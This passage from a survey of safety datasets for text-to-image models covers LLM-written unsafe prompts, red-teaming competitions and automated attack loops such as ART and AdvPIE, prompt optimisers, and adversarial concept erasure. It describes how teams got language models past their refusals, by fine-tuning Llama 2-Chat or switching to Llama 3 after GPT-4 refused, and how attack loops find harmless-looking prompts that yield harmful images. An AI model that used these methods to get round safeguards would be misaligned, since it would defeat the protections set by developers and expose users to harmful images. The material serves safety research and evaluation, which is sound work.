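GPT-4.1-mini did best on everything except cost. Llama Guard 2 would reject about 58 of every 1,000 prompts from GPT-4.1-mini and 179 of every 1,000 from Qwen, so Qwen, the cheapest model, failed about three times as often. The costs are probably per thousand prompts. If so, writing all 44,100 prompts in Sage would cost about $7 with GPT-4.1-mini and $2 with Qwen, a negligible difference compared with the cost of generating the images.

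GPT-4.1-mini's result also shows that a commercial model with safety training can write many unsafe prompts. Lei and colleagues told it that the prompts were for a safety dataset and that it should not refuse. But all the models compared here date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer one may respond differently to the same request.

This test checks the validity of only the text, and it uses Llama Guard, which was designed for conversations with chatbots. Those conversations seldom read like captions. In a separate check of the images, three people reviewed 300 samples, 30 from each of Sage's ten harm categories. They judged whether the unsafe image clearly showed the intended concept and whether the safe prompt had removed the harm but kept the context. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The dataset's labels had an average F1 score of 0.91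 against the reviewers' consensus. Harassment scored lowest, at 0.88, perhaps because it depends on the relationship between the people in a picture.

### Rewriting captions of real photographs

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) took captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and had a language model add something harmful to each one. Each caption gave the model a scene to work from, which it would have had to invent if it had started from a single word. The goal was to retrain CLIP to treat an unsafe caption or image much like its safe counterpart.

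They made their prompt-writing model in two stages. First, they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe captions, some written by hand and some by another language model. This was enough to stop the model from refusing, and it could then write about harms the examples had not covered.

In the second stage, the model wrote two unsafe versions of each safe caption, and a program ranked them. If $t$ is the safe caption and $t^*$ an unsafe version, the score was

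$$\text{score}(t^*, t) = \cos\big(f(t^*), f(t)\big) + h(t^*)$$

where $f$ is CLIP's text encoder and $h$ is 1 if GPT-3.5 judged the caption unsafe and 0 if not. The team then used DPO, the same method that trains image models on preference pairs, to make the writer favour the higher-scoring version. The similarities of two rewrites of one caption seldom differ by anything close to 1, so a harmful version would nearly always beat a harmless one. Between two harmful versions, the one closer to the original won.

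The resulting dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 sets, each containing a real photograph, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image generated from that caption. Each set has everything a safety preference pair needs, but the safe image is a photograph and the unsafe one is synthetic, so an image model trained on these pairs might partly learn to tell photographs from generated pictures.

For each caption, Poppi and colleagues picked one of 20 harm categories at random. This kept the categories balanced but could force an unlikely combination, such as drug use in a caption about a birthday cake. In ViSUv2, a program instead finds the 50 of CoPro's 578 training concepts most similar to the caption and picks one at random for the language model to use. This should make the scenes more coherent, but concepts far from anything in everyday photographs will come up less often.

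Giakoumoglou and colleagues started from news captions for a similar reason. They wanted a variety of real people, places and events, and a safe original to compare with each unsafe prompt. Mistral-Nemo rewrote the captions into prompts covering five kinds of harm: sexual content, gore, harmful stereotypes, self-harm and hate speech. The team told the model to describe one simple scene in plain vocabulary, whereas Lei and colleagues had asked for detailed descriptions with realistic lighting and texture. Neither team reports comparing the two styles.

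The news prompts were for testing generators, not training them. The team made images with five generators, two of them community versions adapted for sexual content. People rated 1,500 of the images, 250 for each kind of harm and 250 from the original captions. Gore prompts produced violent images 89.2% of the time. The rates were lower for sexual content (47.6%), hate speech (46.0%), stereotypes (43.6%) and self-harm (34.5%), counting even mild cases. For every kind of harm, over 96% of the images from the original captions were free of it, so the rewriting caused nearly all of the harm.

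Only about a third of the images generated from the self-harm prompts showed self-harm, while 71.9% showed violence. The language model had followed its instructions when writing the prompts, but the image generators turned many of the scenes into general bloodshed. If a developer used these prompts to train a model, the pairs labelled "self-harm" would mostly teach it about violence.

News captions also name real people, so the rewritten prompts place politicians and performers in degrading scenes. This kind of abuse happens, and a list of abstract concepts would mostly miss it. But a public dataset of such prompts could harm the people it names.

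### Writing both halves together

In CoPro and ViSU, one prompt in each pair exists before the other. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) instead had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the safe and unsafe prompts together. For each of 23 subcategories, such as bullying or counterfeiting, they asked for ten themes with ten pairs under each, which makes 100 pairs per subcategory and 2,300 in total. Asking for themes first pushes the model toward more varied scenes, because it has to choose ten different situations before it writes any prompts.

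Chrabąszcz and colleagues wanted the pairs for activation steering, which alters a model's internal values while it generates an image, without changing its weights. This method requires the two prompts in a pair to differ only in the harm. To check this, they compared the prompts' embeddings and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They report 2,300 pairs both before and after this filter, so either it removed nothing or one of the figures is wrong.

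A pair of prompts with a similarity above 0.7 can still describe very different pictures. One pair in the set, at 0.711, contrasts a person chewing sugar-free gum with a close-up of a rotting tooth. Both prompts concern mouths, but the images would have little else in common, so a model trained on them would not learn clearly what made the second one unacceptable.

The choice of subcategories also strongly affects which prompts in the set count as unsafe. Under "embarrassment", Gemini followed the developers' instructions and wrote an unsafe prompt about a person who walks into a glass door while looking at a phone. Few people would want an image generator to refuse to draw that scene.

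### Repetition

A language model can produce tens of thousands of captions quickly, but they may resemble one another. CoPro needed about eight batches of ten captions for each concept. The model can avoid repeating itself within a batch, but it writes each batch without access to the others, so the same scene, such as a dark alley, can recur across batches.

Self-BLEU measures repetition in wording. For each caption, a program checks how many of its short word sequences also occur in the other captions, and then averages the results. The Vendi score measures variety in meaning. It uses a table $K$ of the similarity between every two of $n$ captions, based on their embeddings:

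$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, numbers that describe how the captions cluster. The score works as an effective count of different captions. A hundred identical captions would score 1, and a hundred completely unrelated ones would score 100.

Self-BLEU and the Vendi score can give different results for the same prompts. Self-BLEU rates "Two men trade punches outside a bar at night" and "a pair of brawlers hit each other by a pub after dark" as different because they share almost no word sequences, while the Vendi score rates them as near-duplicates because their embeddings are close.

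Poppi and colleagues report both measures in *ShieldCLIP*. I2P, the set of prompts from Stable Diffusion users, is by far the most varied by Vendi score, at 99.9, compared with 44.7 for ViSU and 55.1 for ViSUv2. But I2P also repeats its wording the most, with a Self-BLEU of 0.395, compared with 0.304 for ViSU and 0.243 for ViSUv2. The machine-written captions in ViSU and ViSUv2 have more varied wording but cover a narrower range of subjects. A likely reason for the repetition in I2P is that Stable Diffusion users often end their prompts with the same stock phrases about style and lighting, even when their subjects have nothing in common.

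For safety training, variety of subject probably matters more, because the model has to recognise harm in many different scenes. A low Self-BLEU alone is therefore weak evidence that a set is diverse. Both measures also depend on the number of captions, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from other studies, such as Lei and colleagues' figures for their three writers.

### Dependence on the concept list

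A language model writes prompts only about the concepts it is given. To test how much this affects *Latent Guard*, Liu and colleagues trained it on 75 concepts instead of 578. AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.864 on captions about the training concepts, and from 0.944 to 0.884 on captions about 145 concepts not used in training. The longer list therefore helped even with harms not on it, although a shorter list presumably also meant fewer training captions.

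Gaps in a list of concepts can spread from one dataset to the next. The language model Mixtral wrote CoPro's concepts in 2024. CoProV2 reuses all 723 of them and ViSUv2 draws on 578, so any kind of harm Mixtral left out may be missing from all three datasets. Sage has its own list of 810 concepts, but another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, helped write it.

A list of unsafe concepts can also include some that don't belong on it. CoPro's concepts include "LGBTQ+ individuals" alongside "homophobia" and "transphobia", although the first is a group of people and the other two are hostility towards them. CoProV2 instructs a language model to write an offensive caption from whatever concept it receives, then calls for a safe version that doesn't refer to that concept. This works as intended for "homophobia", but the safe version for "LGBTQ+ individuals" could leave out the people as well as the abuse,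 and training on the resulting images could teach the text-to-image model to stop drawing them.

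## What do human and automated red-teaming contribute?

Red-teaming does not have to start from a list of concepts, so it can find failures that nobody predicted. Each successful prompt has also produced at least one picture that a person or classifier judged harmful.

### Adversarial Nibbler: a public competition

In July 2023, researchers from Google, Harvard, the benchmarking group MLCommons and other institutions opened *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public competition to find implicit prompts. A participant typed a prompt on the competition website and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The website shuffled the pictures and did not show which model had made each one. If all the pictures looked harmless, the participant could change the prompt and try again.

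A participant who found a harmful picture selected it and answered four questions about what strategy the prompt used, how someone could reword the prompt to describe the picture openly, what kind of harm the picture showed, and which group of people, if any, the picture targeted.

The first round lasted until October 2023. The website saved every attempt, including the failures, so the data contain about 12,000 different prompts from 214 people. Only 88 of them submitted any pairs of prompts and pictures. They submitted 1,518 pairs in total, and one person supplied more than a third of these.

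Five professional raters then checked each pair. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, with a bonus for variety. At least three raters called the prompt safe in just over half of the pairs. Based on the published counts combined, the prompt met this threshold and the picture didn't in only about 31% of pairs. A developer who wants implicit prompts therefore can't use the whole collection unfiltered.

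The raters may have been too suspicious of the prompts, though, because they judged the picture first and could still see it when they judged the prompt. For example, a request for an alley after closing time looks more sinister next to a picture of a stabbing.

For half of the submissions, participants reported no concrete attack, meaning they could not tell why the model had failed. The attacks they reported most often were sensitive terms such as a nationality or religion (24%), harmless objects that look like something forbidden (14%), combinations of ideas that are harmless separately (11%), and coded language (10%). Raters often disagreed with these reports. Participants reported an unsafe combination 164 times, but a majority of raters saw one in only a single submission. The recorded strategies are therefore better evidence of what participants were trying to do than of why the model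 failed.

Implicit prompts make safety preference pairs easier to build because they already describe a harmless scene, whereas an explicit prompt must be rewritten before it can produce the safe picture. The developer can generate several pictures from the alley prompt and pair one of an empty alley, which is both safe and what the user asked for, with one of a fight.

Over four rounds, the competition collected 6,105 prompts, most of them sexual. *From Seed to Harvest* removed the duplicates, leaving 3,748, less than a quarter of the 15,690 unsafe prompts in CoProV2's training set. Each one took far more human effort than a CoProV2 prompt. Participants had to look at disturbing pictures, and raters spent about five minutes on each pair.

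### ART: a loop of models

*ART* (2024) hands the search over to a language model, the "writer", and a vision-language model, the "guide". Its developers wanted to protect ordinary users who type something innocent and get an unsafe picture, so they looked for prompts that would pass a text filter. The loop has four steps:

1. The writer receives a starting prompt about a cat, a harm category and some keywords, and rewrites the prompt to suit the category.
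2. The image generator draws the new prompt.
3. The guide receives the picture and the prompt, and writes advice on how to bring the picture closer to the category.
4. The writer revises the prompt, and the program returns to the second step.

After 50 rounds, a separate group of classifiers checks all the prompts and pictures. The guide does not classify pictures as safe or unsafe. Neither model learns during the search, and both receive only the latest prompt, so a good idea from ten rounds earlier is lost unless part of it remains in the current prompt.

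ART's training data came from Lexica, the gallery of Stable Diffusion images that also supplied I2P's prompts. The ART team searched it with 81 keywords and collected 1,000 prompts for each. They dropped any prompt that at least one of three text classifiers flagged, and kept the others only if at least one of three image classifiers flagged one of its pictures. This left 8,183 different prompts.

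To train the guide, ART took pairs of these prompts from different categories and had Llama 3 70B explain how to turn the first into the second. GPT-4 and most of the other language models it tried refused. The trained guide then wrote similar advice for about 31,000 examples used to train the writer. In each example, the correct output was the second prompt, exactly as a Lexica user had typed it. Although ART's prompts are machine-written, the writer learned from people's prompts, so its output probably reads more like I2P than like CoPro's captions.

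The team ran the loop five times for each of seven harm categories, which gave 255 prompts per category. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 88% of the prompts passed all four text classifiers. The team counted a prompt as a success if it passed and at least one of five pictures triggered any of six image classifiers. By this measure, 56% of the prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 63% on SDXL. Ordinary photo captions from MSCOCO succeeded 6% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

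This way of counting is generous, because a prompt that produces a flagged picture only 15% of the time has a 56% chance of producing at least one over five attempts. Of the individual pictures from prompts that passed, Q16 flagged about 21% of those from ART's prompts and 1% of those from the photo captions. The gap is still large, but a developer who used ART's prompts to make rejected images would have to discard many of the pictures.

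The results are also weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet unsafe pictures. ART steers its prompts towards a harm for 50 rounds, which an innocent user would not do. The photo captions are closer to innocent use, and the ART paper attributes their 6% mainly to oversensitive classifiers. The experiment does establish that many harmless-looking prompts can produce a flagged picture, but measuring how often people type them would require real usage logs.

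### A newer search, and a check by people

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, built a similar loop called AdvPIE, which needs no training data. One model writes prompts, and another scores both the prompt and the picture for harm. The program keeps a list of the most harmful results and makes the first model more likely to reuse words from prompts that looked safe but led to harmful pictures. A penalty for repetition keeps the prompts varied.

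With Google's Gemma 3 as the judge, AdvPIE succeeded in 58% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, compared with 45% for ART. On FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 59% and 44%. Ma and colleagues also attacked versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 that had gone through *AlignGuard*'s preference-pair training, and AdvPIE succeeded in 30% and 33% of attempts. The lower rates suggest that safety training helped, but the models without it were newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

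Three people then judged 220 prompts and pictures for each method on each generator. A majority agreed that the prompt looked harmless and the picture was harmful in only 11% to 15% of AdvPIE's cases, and all three agreed in 3% or fewer. On FLUX.1-schnell, a majority agreed in 11% of AdvPIE's cases and 5.5% of ART's.

Part of the drop occurs because the automatic test allowed three pictures per prompt, while people judged one picture at a time. But the choice of judge affects the success rate more than the choice of method. Under Google's SafeSearch, an image classifier that covers mainly adult and violent content, AdvPIE's success rate was below 2% on every generator. AdvPIE beat ART under all three automatic judges, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than their success rates.

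### Expanding human prompts by machine

*From Seed to Harvest* combines human and automated red-teaming. The researchers chose 1,000 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence, and drew them from as many participants as possible. They then used the participants' notes to derive seven strategies: coded language, double meanings, visual similarity, vagueness, negation (which image generators often ignore), changing the place, and changing the group of people shown.

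Four language models each wrote five variants of every human prompt for each of seven strategies. A program sorted each batch of 20 into four clusters by the similarity of their embeddings and kept one variant from each cluster, which gave 28 new prompts per original. The models refused some requests, so the final set has 27,650 prompts instead of 28,000. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing.

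The researchers compared the result with the 1,000 originals and with two sets that language models wrote, one from a human prompt but no strategy and the other from a strategy but no human prompt. The first three columns give the share of pictures that each classifier flagged.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 | Places and peoples named | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 58 | 5.28 |
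| Machine, human prompt only | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 186 | 6.34 |
| Machine, strategy only | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 130 | 5.99 |
| Expanded set | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 535 | 7.48 |

The expanded set's success rates were lower than those of the human prompts according to two classifiers and more than twice as high according to another, although the abstract calls them comparable. The comparison also favours the human prompts, because participants had picked out the pictures for those prompts as harmful, often from a dozen. Each generator drew every expanded prompt only once, and nobody selected the results.

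The rise in the Stable Diffusion filter's flag rate is hard to interpret. The filter compares a picture with 17 preset concepts, nearly all of them sexual, yet it flagged 41% of pictures from the bias prompts and 40% from the sexual ones. Either the expanded bias prompts produced a surprising amount of nudity, or the filter was reacting to something other than nudity.

The evidence on diversity is clearer. Shannon entropy measures how many different places and peoples the prompts name and how evenly the mentions are spread:

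$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of mentions that go to place or people $i$. Raising 2 to the power $H$ gives the number of equally common names that would have the same entropy, which rises from about 39 for the human prompts to about 179 for the expanded set.

Some of this increase was inevitable, because the expanded set is 28 times larger and two of the seven strategies involve changing the place or the people. But size can't explain all of it, because the strategy-only set had just 1,050 prompts and still named more than twice as many places and peoples as the human set. Moving the alley to a different city adds a setting that the model might handle differently, but it doesn't add a new kind of harm, and neither measure would detect one.

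### Prompt optimisers

A prompt optimiser is a program that alters a text step by step until a chosen model produces a harmful picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) groups these programs by the access they need. Some use the image generator's internal calculations, while others work only on the text or its embedding, without using the part of the model that removes noise from pictures.

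An optimiser works towards a score rather than good English, so it may produce text that no person would type. *ForceForget* (2026) describes one optimiser that turns a meaningful prompt into a less meaningful one, and another that needs full access to the model it attacks. A prompt that exploits the quirks of one model may also stop working on the next version.

A nonsensical optimised prompt can still produce a valid preference pair, since the rejected picture is harmful and the loss does not depend on whether the prompt makes sense. But the model would learn to respond to strange strings of text, which might not help with the plain requests most people type. Optimised prompts are more useful for preparing a model for deliberate attacks.

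### Mostly tests, seldom training data

Red-team prompts rarely end up in preference pairs. None of the three safety-pair datasets described so far (CoProV2, Sage and SCP-10K) used red-teaming. ART did train on the prompts it collected, but only to build the models that carry out the attack. It also suggests Adversarial Nibbler as a source of better training data for those models.

Red-teaming prompts are usually meant for testing. *Adversarial Nibbler* recommends its prompts for evaluating generators, and *From Seed to Harvest* and *AdvPIE* present their methods as ways to find flaws. *SafeText* (2025) tests its safety-trained model against three optimisers, and Liu and colleagues also tested *AlignGuard* on adversarial prompts.

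One good reason to hold these prompts back is that, as with I2P, they no longer make a fair test once a developer has trained on them. Many are also unavailable. *From Seed to Harvest* withholds its 27,650 prompts because of the risk of misuse, and Ma and colleagues published their code but not the implicit prompts it found. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which concerns language models, recommends keeping adversarial prompts in controlled settings for evaluation.

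### Alternating attack and training

A fixed set of red-team prompts goes out of date as soon as training changes the model. Some developers therefore attack the model, train it against the attack, and attack it again. For image generators, this work mostly concerns concept erasure, which trains a model to stop generating one thing, such as nudity or a painter's style. Concept erasure does not normally use preference pairs.

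An early example is AdvUnlearn, from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024). It places one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta, p^*) + \gamma\, \ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad p^* = \arg\min_p \; \ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta, p)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is to find the input $p^*$ that best brings the erased concept back in the current model. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ so that this input no longer works. The term $\ell_{\text{retain}}$ penalises damage to pictures from ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of that penalty. AdvUnlearn includes this term because adversarial training alone made the pictures considerably worse. In its experiments, training the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, also gave better protection than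 training the network that removes noise.

AdvUnlearn works well against some attacks but not others. In tests for *BARRIER* (2026), two attacks each made Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity about 90% of the time. AdvUnlearn reduced these rates to 3% and 0%, and STEREO, a later method that also trains against attacks, reduced them to 4% and 2%. A third attack still succeeded 66% of the time against AdvUnlearn, compared with 4% against STEREO and 14% against BARRIER, which uses no adversarial training. BARRIER did much worse than AdvUnlearn against the first two attacks.

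Even STEREO does not stop every attack. In one test reported by *VisualErase* (2026), it reduced the success rate of every attack to 0% except for TINA+, a newer attack that succeeded 94% of the time. In another of the paper's tests, TINA+ succeeded 47.5% of the time against STEREO and 42.4% against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the training gave no protection against TINA+ there. *VisualErase* argues that a model has to lose the ability to draw the concept, and that changing how it responds to particular inputs is not enough.

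The protection also reduces picture quality. In the *BARRIER* tests, the score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 31.3 to 29.3 with AdvUnlearn and to 30.2 with STEREO. *TEA* (2026) criticises AdvUnlearn for this loss and for the amount of computing it needs, and *AEGIS* (2026) describes robustly erasing a concept while leaving others intact as an unsolved problem.

Each round of training needs a new attack, so developers have tried to reduce the computation each attack takes. *R.A.C.E* (2024) attacks the model at a single timestep instead of throughout image generation. It covers violence and illegal content as well as nudity. S-GRACE, from *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), builds its attacks from a single sample. It searches for harmful embeddings rather than wording, so it produces no readable prompts that another developer could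 add to a dataset.

Language models offer a closer parallel to the loop in ART, because the attacker there writes ordinary text. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together, so that each adapts to the other. The resulting defender was more robust than one trained only against a fixed set of attacks. Training against a changing defender also kept the attacker's prompts diverse, while an attacker trained alone produced increasingly similar prompts, even when it started from a varied set.

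A similar procedure for safety preference pairs would run a program like ART against a partly trained image generator, pair each new harmful picture with a safe one, and train again. CoProV2, Sage and SCP-10K instead use prompts collected once, before training began, so the pairs could not be updated to address weaknesses that appeared or remained during training.

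## How often do the prompts produce unsafe images?

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *AlignGuard*. They generated images from five sets of prompts and used Q16 and NudeNet to measure each set's inappropriate probability (IP). Ordinary photo captions from MSCOCO had an IP of 0.06. The two sets collected mainly from people's own writing scored 0.36 (I2P) and 0.47 (Unsafe Diffusion). The machine-written sets scored 0.23 (CoPro) and 0.43 (CoProV2).

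Liu and colleagues created CoProV2 because of CoPro's low score. CoPro's captions led to flagged images less often than I2P's prompts, even though many of I2P's prompts did not ask for anything harmful. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), by another team, reports almost the same result for CoPro, with an average IP of 0.223 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ranging from 0.120 for sexual content to 0.319 for self-harm.

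The comparison has no red-team prompts, but Liu and colleagues separately tested four prompt optimisers, which rewrote CoProV2's test prompts to look innocent. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the original prompts had an IP of 0.51. Two of the optimisers lowered it, to 0.43 and 0.48, and the other two raised it, to 0.57 and 0.67.

### From IP to usable pairs

Suppose a developer takes 10,000 prompts of each kind and generates one image from each. A prompt gives a usable pair if that image really is harmful, so that it can serve as the rejected image. The simplest estimate multiplies 10,000 by the IP, but this counts false alarms as usable. A better estimate separates the two kinds of flagged image. If $u$ is the true share of harmful images, $r$ the share of harmful images that the classifiers catch, and $f$ the share of harmless images that they wrongly flag, then the measured IP is

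$$m = r u + f(1-u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

If none of the MSCOCO captions produced a harmful image, every flag was a false alarm and $f$ is 0.06. If the classifiers also miss no harmful images, $r$ is 1, and $u$ for CoPro is 0.17 divided by 0.94, or about 0.18.

| Prompts | IP | Usable pairs, from raw IP | Usable pairs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO captions | 0.06 | 600 | 0 |
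| CoPro | 0.23 | 2,300 | 1,810 |
| I2P | 0.36 | 3,600 | 3,190 |
| CoProV2 | 0.43 | 4,300 | 3,940 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 0.47 | 4,700 | 4,360 |

The correction matters most for the sets with low IP. About 21% of CoPro's flagged images would be false alarms, compared with 7% of Unsafe Diffusion's.

The true false-positive rate is probably higher than 0.06. MSCOCO captions describe kitchens and parks, whereas an unsafe prompt that fails to produce a harmful image often still produces a dark alley or an angry face, which a classifier could easily mistake for harm. At a rate of 0.09, CoPro's estimate falls to 1,540 and Unsafe Diffusion's to 4,180. Classifiers also miss some harmful images, but this affects every set equally. If they caught only 80% of them, all the corrected figures would rise by 27%, and CoProV2 would still give 2.2 times as many usable pairs per prompt as CoPro. The estimate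 also assumes that each pair's safe image is harmless and that 10,000 different prompts are available, although I2P has only 4,703 and Unsafe Diffusion fewer than 1,000.

A low IP mainly adds computing time if the developer checks the images and discards the unusable ones. CoPro needs about 5.5 images for each usable one, compared with 2.5 for CoProV2. CoPro could still supply more usable pairs in total, about 10,200 from its 56,526 captions compared with 9,300 from CoProV2's 23,690.

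CoProV2 had no such check, so harmless images were used in training as rejected examples. By the corrected estimate, they made up about 61% of the rejected images, or 52% if the IP was really 0.51, as it was for the test prompts.

### One prompt set, many figures

IP depends on the base model and the classifier as well as the prompts, and it varies within a prompt set. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Schramowski and colleagues found that I2P's IP ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. Individual prompts differ much more. The researchers estimated that the worst of 25 I2P prompts could be expected to produce inappropriate images 96% of the time.

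Several later studies measured I2P again. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) and *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used Q16 and NudeNet. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined Q16 with a different detector for pornography, and its earlier 2025 version, which includes a supplement, gives the results for each generator. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports results from NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's own filter separately.

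| Base model | Study | Classifiers | I2P images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Schramowski and colleagues | Q16, NudeNet | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | Q16, pornography detector | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Liu and colleagues | Q16, NudeNet | 0.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Xiang and colleagues | Q16, NudeNet | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Liu and colleagues | Q16, NudeNet | 0.35 |
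| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* | Q16, NudeNet | 0.43 |
| SDXL | Liu and colleagues | Q16, NudeNet | 0.31 |
| SDXL | *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | Q16, pornography detector | 0.29 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | *Haste Makes Waste?* | NudeNet | 0.04 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | *Haste Makes Waste?* | Stable Diffusion filter | 0.13 |

The figures differ by 6 to 8 percentage points even with the same base model and the same two classifiers. Different settings explain some of the difference. Xiang and colleagues counted an image as harmful if NudeNet was more than 50% confident about any exposed body part, whereas Schramowski and colleagues counted only genitalia. Some studies also used only part of I2P.

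The disagreement over CoProV2 is larger. Liu and colleagues report 0.43 in their comparison of prompt sets and 0.51 for its test prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the same model, Xiang and colleagues got 0.28 from a random sample of 1,000 prompts. Sampling error would explain only about 3 points either way, and their looser rule for nudity should have raised the figure, so the cause is unclear. They also found a lower IP for CoProV2 than for I2P, which reverses the ranking. The claim that machine-written prompts can match user-written ones on IP therefore depends on whose measurements are right.

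The studies used different sets of prompts from Unsafe Diffusion. Liu and colleagues used 932, almost the whole set. Xiang and colleagues used 904, the number of Lexica prompts and 4chan sentences combined. Zhang and colleagues used 434, the number in the full set without the 4chan sentences. The first two studies measured an IP of 0.52 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the third measured 0.45 on version 1.4.

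### Newer generators

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested six prompt sets on eight open generators released between 2022 and 2025. The rate of unsafe images from I2P prompts fell from 0.34 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.23 on FLUX and 0.22 on HiDream, although it reached 0.57 on Janus Pro. The rate for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*'s own prompts, which state the harm clearly, rose from 0.69 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.76 on FLUX and 0.77 on HiDream.

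Both trends make sense if newer generators follow prompts more closely, because they would then draw the harms a prompt describes more reliably and add unmentioned ones less often. Sexual content is a partial exception, probably because some developers have suppressed it. Xiang and colleagues found that, with 500 sexual prompts from another benchmark, 67% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were harmful, compared with 51% from Stable Diffusion 3. For violent prompts the rates were almost equal, at 53% and 50%.

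*InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, tested five recent generators on I2P's sexual prompts, using a vision-language model as the judge. Only 3% to 16% of the images were pornographic, depending on the generator. The lowest rate, 3.21% on FLUX.2-klein, is barely above 3.20%, the maximum the team gives for any group of benign prompts. Schramowski and colleagues had measured 35% for I2P's sexual category on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they used different classifiers, which may explain part of the drop.

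The same tests included Six-CD, a benchmark that kept a prompt only if at least four of five images were unsafe. Its sexual prompts succeeded only 11% to 55% of the time on the five newer generators, so a high yield on one generator did not guarantee a high yield on another. Prompts from the optimiser Ring-A-Bell did better, at 45% to 60%, even though it had tuned them against early versions of Stable Diffusion. Prompts from another optimiser, MMA-Diffusion, succeeded 1% to 26% of the time.

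*InGuard*'s most effective prompts were based on real images from the internet. A vision-language model wrote prompts intended to recreate these images. Across five generators, between 31% and 77% of the resulting images were pornographic, the highest rate of any prompt set on four of the five. These prompts describe pictures that already exist, so they may be easier to draw than prompts a language model writes from a single word.

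### Unsafe wording and unsafe images

A text classifier cannot replace any of these measurements because it checks whether a prompt describes something harmful, while IP is measured on the generated images. Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the toxicity of an I2P prompt and the share of its images that were inappropriate.

Explicit prompts can also fail to produce unsafe images. A text classifier flagged 94% of the prompts from Lei and colleagues' best writer as unsafe, but only 78% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from that writer's prompts were harmful.

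A prompt's wording is a better guide to whether it will produce a harmful image when the prompt is explicit than when it is implicit. Zhang and colleagues tested several filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without a filter, 79% of their prompts produced a harmful image. A keyword filter reduced this to 12%, while Q16, which checks the finished image, reduced it only to 51%. But they had taken the keywords from the same prompts. A keyword filter would probably catch far fewer of the prompts in I2P, many of which are implicit.

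### How T2I-RiskyPrompt selects its prompts

Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark because they thought existing prompts were too vague to produce harmful images reliably. They started with 12,251 prompts from earlier datasets and from GPT-4o, covering 14 kinds of harm. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to make the scene specific and the harm clear. It refused to rewrite the pornographic ones, so the team trained a version of Llama 3 on GPT-4o's other rewrites and used it to rewrite them. A program removed near-duplicates, and GPT-4o assigned categories, which people checked.

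The next step tested whether the prompts produced the intended harm. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX each generated two images per prompt, using two fixed seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise. People checked the four images for the intended harm and removed the prompts that had failed to produce it. After all the steps, 6,432 prompts remained, just over half of the original collection. They had produced 20,792 harmful images, an average of 3.2 per prompt.

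To compare T2I-RiskyPrompt with five other benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues generated one image per prompt on each of eight generators. On average, classifiers flagged 74% of the images from T2I-RiskyPrompt, 55% from the next highest benchmark and 32% from I2P. The test reused one of the seeds from the selection stage, so some prompts had already produced unsafe images with that seed on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. This had little effect on the average, which was 73% for the other six generators. Rewriting and selecting the prompts both contributed to the high rate, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

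The benchmark's main results use a looser measure, which counts a prompt as successful if either of two images is harmful. On average, 79% of prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 92% on Stable Diffusion 3. These figures are shares of prompts, so they are not comparable with an IP, which is a share of images.

### What is lost when low-yield prompts are discarded

Selecting prompts this way removes pairs that would teach the model nothing about safety, but it can also remove prompts that produce unsafe images only some of the time. *No Safe Dose* (2026) generated 16 images from each of 256 prompts. Of these prompts, 57% produced no unsafe images, 40% produced some, and 2% produced only unsafe images. About 16% of all the images were unsafe. A developer who generated one image per prompt and kept only the prompts whose image was unsafe would keep about 16% of the prompts and discard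 almost two-thirds of those that could produce an unsafe image.

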